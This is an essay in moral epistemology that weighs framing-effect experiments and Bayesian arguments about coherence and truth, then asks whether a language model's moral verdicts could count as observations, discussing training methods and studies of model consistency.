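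Schechter warns against a careless version of this argument, which holds that a belief loses its justification if irrelevant factors influenced it. In his example, he goes for a walk because the sun is out, turns corners more or less at random, and learns from a menu that a new ice cream shop also sells knishes. The weather strongly influenced his belief, but the belief is still justified because he read the menu. He thinks the serious worry about moral judgments is that no relevant factors influenced them. A realist could therefore accept everything biologists say about irrelevant influences and still face this worry.

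This worry also arises without any premise about evolution if moral properties have no effects at all, as many philosophers think. In that case, it seems that people would have formed exactly the same moral beliefs had the moral facts been different. Someone who formed detailed opinions about the inhabitants of a planet that had never affected her would be right only by luck, and the same seems true of moral beliefs.

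A common reply is that basic moral truths could not have been different. On the standard account of "if" sentences, any claim about what would have happened if something impossible had been the case is true. So it is trivially true that if cruelty had not been wrong, people would not have believed it was. But this does not show that their judgments respond to moral facts, because the same holds for any belief in a necessary truth, however it was formed. If a pupil tosses a coin to decide whether 1,009 is prime and gets the right answer, it is also trivially true that the pupil would not have believed 1,009 was prime if it had not been.

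Another reply, which Schechter notes, is that the argument shows at most that people lack moral knowledge. Their moral beliefs could still be true and justified, and he thinks a realist could accept that. This is a fair defence of realism, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether her moral beliefs are likely to be true. Schechter himself considers the lack of a good explanation of their reliability the most pressing objection of this kind.

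David Enoch has proposed that survival connects our moral beliefs with the moral facts, even though the facts never caused the beliefs. Evolution favours whatever helps creatures survive and reproduce, and survival is, on the whole, good. So the dispositions that evolution gave us should lead us towards moral beliefs that are roughly true.

The explanation uses a moral premise, that survival is good, to show that moral beliefs are reliable. Realists reply that people also can't show that eyesight is reliable without using it. But Ines and Tomas can adapt this explanation as easily as they adapted the theory about group loyalty. Tomas can start from the premise that the survival of communities is good, and Ines from the premise that suffering is bad, so each account depends on the code it is meant to support.

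Brink can reject the argument from causal isolation at its first step, because he thinks natural facts constitute moral facts, and natural facts have effects. The arguments that Schechter considers are aimed at realists who deny that moral properties are natural. But Brink's view doesn't settle whose judgments respond to wrongness, since Ines and Tomas disagree about which natural facts constitute wrongness.

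### What happens when the order of cases changes

Psychologists can test moral judgments without settling such disagreements. If someone would judge a case differently because of something that plainly doesn't matter, such as which case she read just before it, at least one of those judgments would be wrong, whatever the truth is. Demaree-Cotton (2014) collected such experiments in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* to find out how often this happens.

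Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron told people about Nick, who is selling a car that he knows may have a serious defect. The buyer, Kathy, asks which year's cars were defective, and he lies. Participants rated how immoral this was when Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Half read the stranger version first, and 88 per cent of them rated lying to a friend as worse than lying to a stranger. The other half read the friend version first, and only 66 per cent of them did. Demaree-Cotton infers that the order determined whether about 22 per cent of people rated lying to a friend as worse.

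Her survey covers professional philosophers too. The table gives a few of the results.

| Judgment | Who judged | One order | Other order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lie about the car is worse when the buyer is a friend | Participants in Haidt and Baron's study | 88% | 66% |
| Switching the trolley is acceptable | Participants in a trolley study | 94% | 78% |
| Pushing the man off the footbridge is acceptable | The same participants | 46% | 48% |
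| In a dilemma about a vest, acting and failing to act are morally equivalent | Non-academics | 44% | 33% |
| The same | Philosophers specialising in ethics | 38% | 17% |

The ethicists' answers shifted by 21 points and the non-academics' by 11, so training doesn't reliably prevent such shifts. But the order made no significant difference to verdicts about the footbridge. Demaree-Cotton calculates that, across the studies in which order or wording had an effect, on average about 80 per cent of people would have given the same verdict either way. She considers this good enough for moral intuitions to have some initial justification. She also expects everyday judgments to be less affected, because many of the experiments used strange and difficult dilemmas.

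The 80 per cent figure is probably too high. It comes from comparing two groups, which misses changes that cancel out. If reading the stranger version first moved 30 people in a hundred towards one answer and 8 towards the other, the groups would differ by 22 points, although the order had decided 38 people's answers. Asking the same people twice avoids this problem. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports that people changed their verdicts on dilemmas in which someone must sacrifice one person to save others, although they had no new information or reason to change. Incompatible verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances can't both be correct, so it is hard to treat verdicts on such dilemmas as data for moral theories.

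How confident people are in a verdict seems to predict somewhat whether it will last. In Jennifer Wright's 2010 experiments, the order in which people saw the cases changed their verdicts on some of them, but the verdicts they held confidently stayed stable. This supports Rawls's decision to set aside hesitant judgments, and a realist could use confidence to pick out the spontaneous judgments that deserve the most attention.

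Stable judgments can still be inaccurate, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too low. Haidt and Baron's figures show how little a test of consistency can establish. Suppose there is a correct answer to whether Nick's lie is worse when he tells it to a friend. If it is worse, then 12 per cent of one group and 34 per cent of the other were mistaken, an average of 23 per cent. If it isn't, 88 per cent and 66 per cent were mistaken, an average of 77 per cent. We can't learn from the experiment which average is the true rate of error, because that depends on whether it is worse to lie to a friend.

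## How credible the inputs must be before coherence counts as evidence

Haidt and Baron's experiment can't show how often people are right about lying, but a coherentist might hope she doesn't need to know. If enough moral judgments fit together, perhaps the fit is a reason to trust them, however doubtful each one was at first. Brandt denied this because he thought coherence could justify nothing unless some of the judgments had initial credibility. Epistemologists have had the same argument about witnesses and memories, and probability theory settles much of it.

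### Witnesses who tell the same story

In 1946 C. I. Lewis described several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone might be only slight evidence. But the witnesses could have told a huge number of false stories, so it would be very surprising if they all told the same one. Lewis compared this with drawing marbles from a large lot and getting the only white one every time. He thought that memories support one another in the same way, but only if each memory has a little credibility of its own. Otherwise, no amount of agreement will make any of them credible.

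BonJour used the same example against Lewis. He thought it showed that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), so long as the witnesses are independent. He even allowed that they might be habitual liars, since at some point the truth of their story would be the only available explanation of their agreement. He said the same about spontaneous beliefs. If he was right, Brink could answer Brandt without showing that any moral judgment is credible by itself.

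### Ten travellers and a flood

Suppose Tomas is 10 per cent confident that the council did wrong by opening the sluice. Ten travellers from different countries then pass through the valley. Each hears the facts and judges, without consulting the others, that the council did wrong. Let *r* be the probability that a traveller would make this judgment if it were true, and *f* the probability that she would make it if it were false. As in Petra's case, these probabilities are degrees of confidence.

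Write *A* for the claim that the council did wrong and *E* for the fact that all *n* travellers affirm it. Bayes's theorem gives

P(*A* | *E*) / P(not-*A* | *E*) = [P(*A*) / P(not-*A*)] × [P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | not-*A*)].

If the judgments are independent, the probability that all the travellers affirm the claim is *r*ⁿ if it is true and *f*ⁿ if it is false. So

posterior odds = prior odds × (*r*/*f*)ⁿ.

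Tomas's prior odds are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. With ten travellers, the result depends on *r* and *f* as follows.

| *r* | *f* | (*r*/*f*)¹⁰ | Tomas's new confidence that the council did wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 57.7 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.017 | 0.002 |

When *r* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.4, each traveller is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. One traveller's report would raise Tomas's confidence from 0.1 to 0.14, but ten matching reports raise it to 0.87. This is the amplification Lewis had in mind, and if considered judgments are like this, a coherentist can build a strong case from judgments that are individually weak evidence.

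When *r* equals *f*, the travellers are just as likely to condemn the council whether or not it did wrong. Their agreement therefore gives Tomas no additional reason to believe that it did, whether there are ten of them or ten thousand. Brandt suspected that people are likewise just as likely to hold a considered judgment whether or not it is true.

When *r* is lower than *f*, the travellers' agreement is strong evidence that the council was right. If someone's considered judgments are like this, perhaps because he grew up among slaveholders and is judging a slave market, he will usually get further from the truth by fitting his other beliefs around them.

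The calculation assumes that the travellers' judgments are conditionally independent, which Olsson (2002) argues is the right requirement in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* Once we suppose that the claim is true, or that it is false, one judgment must make no further difference to the probability of another. This still allows one judgment to help Tomas predict the next. If the travellers are at all reliable, hearing one condemn the council should make him expect the same from the others.

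Even a small doubt about this assumption can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose Tomas thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that all ten travellers grew up in the same religion, which would have led them to condemn the council whatever the truth. Otherwise they are independent, with *r* at 0.6 and *f* at 0.4. The probability that all ten condemn the council is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.0160 if it did wrong, and 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.4¹⁰ = 0.0101 if it didn't. His confidence that it did wrong rises only to 0.15, instead of the 0.87 it would reach without the doubt. Ten judges this weak would rarely all agree, even about something true, so when they do, a common religion is the better explanation.

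Independence is even harder to assume for ten judgments that one person makes about different cases. The same upbringing and temperament shape all of them, and she remembers the earlier ones when she makes the later ones.

### Whether agreement can create credibility

In 1997 the philosopher Michael Huemer used a calculation like this one against BonJour. A report has no credibility of its own if hearing it leaves the probability of the claim unchanged, which happens only when *r* equals *f*. If two such reports are conditionally independent, hearing both also leaves the probability unchanged. Olsson extended the proof to reports with different contents, such as one witness saying that Robert has a gun and another saying that he is a professional criminal. The extension matters in ethics, where most beliefs in a coherent set support one another but have different contents.

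BonJour's habitual liars look like a counterexample, but they aren't. Van Cleve explains why with a formula of Huemer's. Suppose two independent witnesses each name one of *n* equally likely answers, and each is right with probability *p*. If they agree, the probability that they are right is

(*n* − 1)*p*² / [(*n* − 1)*p*² + (1 − *p*)²].

A report needs only to be better than chance for coherence to support it. Lewis once implied that a memory must be more likely true than false before coherence can help it, which was too strong. For example, two witnesses who are each right only 30 per cent of the time about the last digit of a number plate are usually wrong, but with ten possible digits they are still right three times as often as someone guessing. If they agree, there is a 62 per cent chance that they are right.

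This is less helpful for moral judgments, because a verdict on the council has only one alternative. If two people are each right 30 per cent of the time about a yes-or-no question and they agree, the formula gives a 16 per cent chance that they are right. More detailed agreement might count for more. Duddy (2014), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, argues that proofs like Huemer's don't apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. A bare verdict of "wrong" has no such details, but two people who give the same verdicts on ten different cases have matched on one of 1,024 possible patterns.

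Huemer later concluded that his argument was mistaken. In *Weak Bayesian Coherentism* (2007) and *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), he argued that a coherentist can reject conditional independence. People who insist that witnesses be independent mainly want to exclude the witness who copies another's story. They can do so with a weaker condition, which requires only that once the first witness has affirmed the claim, the second is more likely to affirm it if it is true than if it is false.

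For example, suppose two strangers each offer to tell you the last digit of the code to a safe. You think there is a 10 per cent chance that both know it and will tell the truth. Otherwise both are liars, and each will pick one of the nine wrong digits at random. The first stranger says "seven". The probability that the digit is seven was 10 per cent before she spoke and is still 10 per cent, so her report alone is no evidence. Then the second stranger also says "seven". The probability that the digit is seven and they both know it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The probability that it is something else and two liars both picked seven is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1/81, which is also 0.01. So there is now a 50 per cent chance that the digit is seven. In this case BonJour is right that agreement can make reports credible even when neither is credible on its own.

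Huemer noticed that under the weaker condition, if neither report has any credibility of its own, the probability of a claim also rises when both witnesses fail to affirm it. This is harmless in the case of the safe. If neither stranger says "seven", its probability rises to 11 per cent, because they may well be liars who have ruled out the digits they named. Huemer still thought that coherentists would want to avoid the consequence, so he suggested instead that a report lacks credibility if it makes no difference when the other witness fails to back it up. But if a report makes no difference without backing and raises the probability with it, then it must raise the probability somewhat before anyone knows what the other witness will say. Each report therefore still has a little credibility of its own on this account.

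The example of the safe also depends on two assumptions that are hard to make about moral judgments. The first is that liars would give different answers, but people with a common upbringing tend to make the same mistakes. The second is that the strangers may know the code. If you were certain that neither had ever had contact with the safe or its owner, you would attribute their agreement to coincidence. Similarly, if nothing connected moral judgments with moral facts, the judgments would agree just as often whatever the facts were, and their agreement would be no evidence about those facts. This is true whether or not the judgments are independent, because evidence supports a claim only if the evidence is more probable when the claim is true. Huemer (2006), reviewing Olsson's book *Against Coherence*, had already admitted that his weaker condition is no easier for a coherentist to justify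 than the assumptions it replaces.

### Why more coherence need not mean more truth

Two theorems show that, given some plausible assumptions, a more coherent set of moral judgments is not always more likely to be true, even when the judgments have some credibility and other things are equal.

The theorems concern numerical measures of coherence. One measure divides the probability that all the beliefs in a set are true by the probability that at least one is. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the same probability by the product of the beliefs' separate probabilities. Philosophers disagree about which measure is best, but the theorems apply to any measure that depends only on how probable the beliefs and their combinations are. The theorems assume conditionally independent sources that are better than chance but not perfect.

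In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann ask whether greater coherence always makes us more justified in believing what such sources report. To isolate the effect of coherence, they compare sets of claims whose sources are equally reliable. The sets also have the same probability of being entirely true before any reports come in. Their proof uses sets of three claims, like the two below.

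| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial chance that all three claims are true | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly two true | 0% | 20% |
| Exactly one true | 90% | 0% |
| None true | 0% | 70% |
| Chance that all are true once a source has affirmed each, if *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 | 90% | 81% |
| The same, if *r* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.4 | 20% | 23% |

Set A is more likely to be wholly true when the sources are good. Good sources might make one mistake, which can be enough for Set B to contain a falsehood, but they are very unlikely to make the two that Set A would require. Poor sources are quite likely to make several mistakes, and Set B is then more likely to be wholly true because it would usually take three mistakes for it to contain a falsehood. So whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, there is some level of reliability at which that set is less likely to be wholly true than the other.

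Olsson's 2005 theorem is about two witnesses who make the same report. He fixes the initial probability that the witnesses are reliable, varies the initial probability of what they report, and lets their agreement change how reliable we think they are. For any nontrivial measure of coherence, he can choose the probabilities so that the more coherent case is less likely to be true.

These results make it harder to use coherence to choose between moral codes. Even if Ines's code were more coherent than Tomas's, and both rested on judgments somewhat better than chance, hers wouldn't necessarily be more likely to be correct. Which code is more likely to be correct could depend on how much better than chance the judgments were.

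Coherentists have several answers to these results. *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (Meijs and Douven 2007) describes various ways to avoid them, and Huemer questions nearly every assumption behind them. For example, he denies that coherence depends only on what the sources report. An unlikely story is impressive when two witnesses tell it independently but not when one witness tells it twice, although the content is the same. He also thinks that "other things being equal" should include the initial probability of each claim, and the theorem no longer follows if we hold those probabilities fixed too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a coherentist who keeps adding such conditions may end up making coherence a sign of truth by definition.

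A more modest answer is that coherence can be a useful but imperfect guide to truth. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost all the established measures, greater coherence usually goes with a higher probability of truth. Hartmann and Trpin argue that coherence is probably the best guide to truth available when people lack more direct evidence. This answer would suit ethics well, but only if moral judgments are more accurate than chance to begin with.

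### Using agreement to find out who is reliable

A coherentist may answer that agreement can itself show which sources are better than chance. Olsson and Stefan Schubert found that, in a standard case and by some measures, greater coherence makes it more probable that the sources are reliable, but Schubert later proved that no measure has this property in general. The coherentist's answer may be closer to what BonJour meant, since he thought agreement among the witnesses would eventually force us to conclude that they were telling the truth.

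Suppose Tomas starts out undecided about the council, and thinks it equally likely that the ten travellers are good judges, with *r* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.1, or that each is in effect tossing a coin. All ten then condemn the council. The probability of this is about 0.17 if they are good judges (0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰) and about 0.001 if they are tossing coins (0.5¹⁰). Tomas should now be more than 99 per cent confident that they are good judges. He has learned this from their agreement, without checking any verdict against the moral facts. But each verdict already had some credibility for him, because he started out thinking there was an even chance that the travellers were good judges.

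The result also depends on which explanations he considers. Suppose he adds a third, that the travellers share an upbringing that would make them all give the same verdict, which is as likely to be wrong as right. If he thinks the three explanations equally likely at first, hearing the travellers agree should raise his confidence that they share an upbringing to 74 per cent and lower his confidence that they are good judges from 33 per cent to 26 per cent.

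A coherentist should therefore care most about agreement that a common upbringing can't easily explain. If people from societies with very different religions and interests condemn the same practice, that is better evidence than unanimity within one society. If a slaveholder's daughter feels that the slave market is wrong, despite everything her parents taught her, her feeling may be better evidence than the indifference of her ten brothers. Evolution or some other influence common to all humans might still explain agreement across societies.

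### How much credibility Brink needs

In principle, Brink's reply works even if the judgments have very little initial credibility. The table below shows how good each judgment must be to raise someone's confidence in a claim from 10 to 50 per cent, assuming that *f* is 1 − *r*.

| Number of independent judgments that affirm the claim | Value of *r* needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.555 |
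| 100 | 0.506 |

If a hundred moral judgments are independent, their agreement could be strong evidence even if each is barely more reliable than a coin toss. But if they all reflect one upbringing, they may count for little more than a single judgment, which would have to be right nine times out of ten to be as strong evidence. So Brink needs moral judgments to be either highly credible, or slightly credible and largely independent. The arguments about upbringing and evolution cast doubt on whether they are credible at all.

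Some coherentists think that believing a claim gives it enough initial credibility for coherence to add to. Ted Poston, whose position Syndicate's *Reason and Explanation* discusses, accepts that coherence can't raise the probability of beliefs that have no initial probability, but holds that believing something gives it some merit. Catherine Elgin said something similar in her 1996 book *Considered Judgment*. Van Cleve points out that this view grants credibility to superstition and wishful thinking just as it does to perception. It would also give Ines's principle and Tomas's the same initial credibility.

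Knight gives a different reason in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*. Nobody can be sure that moral subjectivism is false, and if subjectivism is true, believing a moral claim helps to make that claim true. So the fact that someone believes a claim makes it slightly more probable. This is an ingenious defence but an odd one for Brink to rely on, because it gives moral judgments credibility only to the extent that his own realism might be mistaken. Knight adds that removing distortions such as fear and self-interest may also bring judgments closer to the truth if realism is correct. That would help Brink, but it assumes that judgments made without these distortions are more accurate than chance.

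### Whether this is weak foundationalism

BonJour defined weak foundationalism as the view that some beliefs have a little justification of their own, too little for knowledge, and that coherence can increase it. Brink seems to need a very similar view. Huemer thinks a coherentist who grants individual beliefs some credibility has given up a central reason for being a coherentist.

Brink denies that reflective equilibrium is foundationalist. He argues that considered judgments get their justification from cohering with other beliefs. Knight replies by describing two perfectly coherent but incompatible packages of judgments, principles and background theories. A person is justified in accepting one package rather than the other only because she holds the judgments in it. Knight concludes that the judgments provide some justification that coherence doesn't. But this is a very thin kind of foundation,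 since Sayre-McCord could agree that what a person believes determines what she is justified in believing, and still deny that any belief has justification of its own.

A better reply for Brink is that initial credibility isn't a kind of justification. If *r* is higher than *f*, a judgment is evidence for what it affirms, as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. The reading isn't justified, and a person who knows nothing about thermometers can't learn much from it. Likewise, on BonJour's account, Petra can't rely on her judgment about the drifter unless she believes that such judgments are usually right. *Why Bayesian Coherentism Isn't Coherentism* draws a similar distinction between how well justified a proposition is and how strongly it confirms others.

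This keeps foundations out of the theory for the moment, but Petra still needs a reason to believe that her judgments are usually right. If coherence is her only reason, she is reasoning in a circle, because coherence is evidence only if her judgments already have some chance of being credible. If she is justified in trusting them without any reason, that trust is a foundation, although it is a belief about her judgments rather than about right and wrong.

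The remaining possibility is that Petra's judgments only have to be better than chance, whether or not she has any reason to think so. Epistemologists call a condition like this external, because it can hold without the believer knowing that it does. Van Cleve thinks coherentists must always rely either on an external condition or on something known without appeal to coherence. For instance, before anyone can use the agreement of witnesses as evidence, the witnesses must really have testified, and this must be either known without appeal to coherence or treated as an external condition. He thinks foundationalists need more than weak foundations, because people must know what they seem to remember or perceive, not just find it slightly credible. Brink could agree that Petra must know what her own judgments are without accepting any moral foundations, since knowing that she condemned the magistrate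 is knowing something about herself.

An external condition would suit a moral realist, because Ines's judgments could then be evidence and Tomas's not, even if both are equally sure of their own reliability. But it would make justification depend on something besides coherence, as would the requirement that some moral judgments really respond to moral facts. Brink would therefore avoid weak foundationalism only by giving up coherentism.

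## Whether an AI system's moral verdicts could work as observations

Nobody has a record of everything that shaped Petra's judgment about the drifter. Her parents, her reading and her temperament all played some part, and she can only guess how much. The developers of a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, do know what text it learned from and which answers they rewarded. If the model answers that framing the drifter would be wrong, they can investigate where that answer came from.

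For a system's moral verdict to work as an observation in the way Brink's reply needs, it would have to meet five conditions:

1. The system did not infer the verdict from its moral principles.
2. The system did not choose the verdict.
3. The verdict can contradict the principles that the system states.
4. The verdict arose because of morally relevant features of the case.
5. Someone has good reason to think that such verdicts are reliable.

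BonJour would have wanted the system itself to have the reason mentioned in the last condition. But Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, holds that a language model's "judgments" are outputs, not beliefs. If he is right, the model has no moral beliefs for its verdicts to justify. Its verdicts might still work as observations for its users, as a thermometer's readings do, if those users have reason to trust them.

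### How a language model reaches a verdict

A language model is a network of simple calculations that depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers have the network repeatedly predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers so that the network would assign a slightly higher probability to the words that actually came next. The writing includes court reports, novels, sermons and advice columns, so a network that predicts it well must pick up what people tend to call cruel or unfair, and it picks up their prejudices too.

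Developers then train the model towards the answers they prefer. They usually start with examples of good answers. Next, human raters compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer the raters will prefer. The developers adjust the language model until its answers score well on the reward model. The company Anthropic developed a variant called constitutional AI, in which an AI system makes many of these comparisons by applying a written list of principles, the "constitution". Brophy says the constitution's sources included the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

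The numbers are normally fixed before anyone types in the story of the magistrate. If the user asks for a one-word answer, the network calculates a probability for every word it could produce, perhaps 97 per cent for "wrong" and 2 per cent for "permissible", and a program uses these probabilities to pick one. This is an immediate verdict, an answer the system gives without first writing out any reasoning. The system can also write several paragraphs of reasoning first, and each word then affects the probabilities of the words that follow, including the verdict.

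### Inference, choice and contradiction

The network might apply a rule in the many calculations it makes between the story and the answer, much as Petra may have applied a childhood rule too quickly to notice. An immediate verdict would still look spontaneous, because no written argument leads up to it. Researchers can look inside the network for signs that it is applying a rule. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers could identify broad moral categories from the activity in a network's middle layers, though nobody had explicitly taught it those categories. That network seems to sort cases by moral kind, but it might do this with or without anything like a principle.

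Written reasoning doesn't show that a model inferred its verdict, because the verdict may depend little on the argument that precedes it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared the explanations and choices of 13 models, using a scale of moral development that runs from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Some models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices.

People can partly choose a model's verdict, although the model itself doesn't choose it in any ordinary sense. A user can ask for a Kantian's answer and then for a utilitarian's, and get both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can respond from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint, so someone who wants a particular verdict can often get it.

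The developers' choices matter more, because observations can't correct a person who decides in advance what she will observe. Rawls had a similar worry in 1951 about judgments that people reach by applying ethical principles. A model trained on a constitution may give its verdict without consulting the constitution, but the constitution still helped to produce the verdict, so agreement between them is no evidence for the constitution. The verdict might still be a fair test of another theory, such as Petra's utilitarianism, if nobody used that theory in training.

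Models' verdicts can contradict their stated principles. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* mentions research on "moral hypocrisy", the gap between the abstract principles a model endorses and its judgments about concrete cases. Petra's contradictions mattered because they eventually changed her theory. A model may withdraw a principle when a user points out a contradiction, but if its weights are fixed, the next conversation starts from the same network.

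This also weakens BonJour's argument about the long run, which assumes that new observations could upset a system at any time. If developers have fixed a network's parameters, no observation can upset it, so its stability is not evidence of truth.

### Whether the relevant features produce the verdict

Language models are good at listing what matters in a moral case. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers had written rubrics listing the points a good analysis should cover. When earlier researchers marked models' free-form answers against these rubrics, strong models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent. Zhu and Lazar thought this was unfair, since a good answer needn't mention everything, so they asked the models to write rubrics themselves, as the philosophers had. On 100 dilemmas, the rubrics of three leading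 models covered between 83.6 and 89 per cent of the philosophers' points, according to an automated judge.

Four much smaller models covered between 81.2 and 86.2 per cent, although their free-form answers were considerably worse. This suggests that writing a rubric mainly tests whether a model knows what people say about such cases. A model can know that a broken promise is relevant without answering "wrong" because of it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes this as the difference between moral performance (producing acceptable answers) and moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). It credits the distinction to Julia Haas and colleagues, who warn that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Zhu and Lazar leave open whether models judge for the right reasons.

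One way to test whether an AI system's moral verdicts could work as observations is to reword a case without changing anything that matters morally. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) describes a 2022 study in which researchers reversed models' verdicts this way. Those models were far weaker than today's, but the test is a good one. If "the council opened the sluice" and "the sluice was opened by the council" get different verdicts, the verdicts depend partly on the wording.

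Testing whether a model responds to the right facts is harder, because someone has to decide which facts those are. Suppose researchers move the flooded homes from downstream into the valley, and the verdict changes from "permissible" to "wrong". Ines would say the model responded to something irrelevant, and Tomas would say it responded to the most important fact in the case.

### Reasons to think the verdicts reliable

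Joshua May, who wrote with Haas about moral competence, told the University of Alabama at Birmingham that talk of AI "moral expertise" presumes "a capacity that we don't have tests for". He and his colleagues propose ways to develop such tests.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes a more ambitious proposal from Carl Shulman. Developers would build several very capable AI systems that reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and another to simplicity. The developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the best performers moral questions. The test results would give people a reason to trust the systems' methods that didn't come from ethics, which no other method of checking moral judgments has provided.

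The problem is that systems can use the same method but start from different intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog admits that careful reflection might only make a system's views more coherent, so a system that began with the wrong intuitions would still be wrong. One system might start from Ines's principle and another from Tomas's, and both might forecast the next flood perfectly. The proposal could still expose a system that reasons badly.

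### Learning from a world in which harm leaves traces

The best case for extending Brink's reply to language models comes from the philosopher Peter Railton's account of human intuition. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, compares moral intuition to a native speaker's sense of grammar, as Rawls did. Railton thinks both come from a complicated mental model that the person has built from experience and corrected whenever its predictions failed. The person is aware only of the result, a feeling that something is wrong. So a judgment can be spontaneous and still carry a lot of information.

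Railton tested this idea informally on his students with new versions of the trolley problem. In one, you can stop the trolley only by beckoning to a man across the track, who will step in front of it and die. Between 60 and 70 per cent of students said you shouldn't beckon. In another, you can wave five workers off the track, but a bystander will follow the same signal, step onto the track and die. Between 70 and 90 per cent said you should wave. Both deaths happen at a distance, so Greene's suggestion that people react against harming someone up close doesn't explain the difference.

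Railton also asked the students whether they would trust a roommate less for acting in these ways. Most said they would if she had beckoned, or had pushed the man off the footbridge, but not if she had waved. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) he suggests that people judge such acts partly by imagining what kind of person would do them, drawing on long experience of whom to trust. He calls the polls only suggestive because they weren't controlled experiments.

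In the same paper he asks whether the general learning methods that let machines pick up grammar from text might also let them pick up the ethically relevant features of human life. A defender of AI verdicts can now say that they largely have. Harm leaves traces in what people write. Victims complain, sue and warn their friends, and people who break promises make excuses. A network that predicts such text well probably has to represent who hurt whom and whether the harm was intentional. Its immediate verdicts draw on these representations, so they seem to have much the same standing as Petra's.

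But learning improves only what feedback corrects. A student who trusts the wrong roommate will eventually find out, but if she is wrong about whether to push the man off the footbridge, she will find out only that other people disagree with her. Similarly, pretraining corrects a network for failing to predict that the neighbours condemned a theft, not for being wrong about theft. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* makes a related objection to Railton's account of human intuitions. It argues that philosophers who rely on intuitions still need to give reasons to trust them, however sophisticated the learning that produced them.

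Brink's naturalism provides part of an answer. If an act's wrongness consists partly in the harm it does, then a network that represents harm represents part of what makes acts wrong. Whether harm to outsiders counts as much as harm to neighbours is a separate question, and human writing contains plenty of support for both Ines's view and Tomas's.

### The case that the model is isolated

Tomas stood on the riverbank and saw the water reach a house. A text-only model would receive a written report of this from someone who had already decided that the house was worth mentioning. If the writer left out the people inside, the model couldn't check the scene for them.

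This alone doesn't isolate the model. Petra also judged from a description, and so does anyone who reads about the doctor and the five patients. Many newer models also take in images. A critic can reply that Petra drew on her own experience of pain, fear and unfair blame, while the model had only more descriptions to draw on. But people who have never been in prison can learn from reading that prison is terrible, so descriptions can evidently teach readers a lot about experiences they haven't had.

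The developers' control over the rewards is a more serious problem. They can keep adjusting a model until its verdicts fit their principles, just as van Cleve's novelist can make all her witnesses agree. If a company's model agrees with the company's constitution in 99 per cent of cases, that shows that the training worked, but it isn't evidence that the constitution's principles are correct.

Still, developers reward a model's answers to some cases, and the model then has to answer millions of others, so they don't write each verdict as a novelist writes each line. Some of those answers will surprise the developers. The raters who compare answers also don't invent their preferences to suit a plot. If the raters' judgments respond to moral facts, the rewards could make the model's verdicts respond to those facts too, at least to some extent.

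### Moral knowledge at second hand

This suggests that a model could be connected with the moral facts through testimony, just as someone who has never seen the river can know from a neighbour that it is high. Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, argues that people can learn moral facts from testimony too. In one of his examples, Jimmy sits on a hiring committee with women who notice signs of sexism that he misses. When they tell him that an applicant is sexist, he believes them and seems to have learned something.

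Jones goes much further and takes seriously the idea that all justification for moral beliefs ultimately comes from testimony. He points out that there are child prodigies in mathematics but apparently none in ethics, which is what we'd expect if everyone had to learn morality from others. An obvious objection is that the first speaker had nobody to learn from. Jones answers that this speaker only had to be reliable, and supports this with a case from Jennifer Lackey. Hospital staff mistakenly tell Hans that his brain surgery will make him hallucinate trees. He then sees a real tree and mentions it to Bruno, who knows nothing about the surgery. Bruno is justified in believing that the tree is there, even though Hans isn't.

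If that is right, a language model could pass on moral knowledge without having justified beliefs, or any beliefs at all. It would only need to reliably relay the judgments of reliable people. This position fits language models best because it gives the same explanation for their successes and their prejudices.

A second-hand connection limits what a verdict can add. Suppose a model learned about the sluice only from the reports of the ten travellers who condemned the council. Its verdict could be good evidence for Tomas if he hasn't met the travellers, but it shouldn't change his confidence if he has already heard all ten. Ten models that learned from the same reports would add no more than one. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same writing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

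### A model trained on reversed comparisons

Suppose raters compare 100,000 pairs of actions and mark the better one in each. Developers then train two copies of a pretrained network, one on these marks and the other with the mark in every pair switched to the other action.

Reward models commonly give each option a score *s*, and put the probability that raters prefer *a* to *b* at

1 / (1 + e^(*s*(*b*) − *s*(*a*))).

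If telling a patient the truth scores 2 and lying to him scores 0, the probability that raters prefer the truth is 0.88. Changing the sign of every score makes 0.88 the probability that they prefer the lie. So any scores that fit the original marks fit the switched marks exactly as well once their signs are changed.

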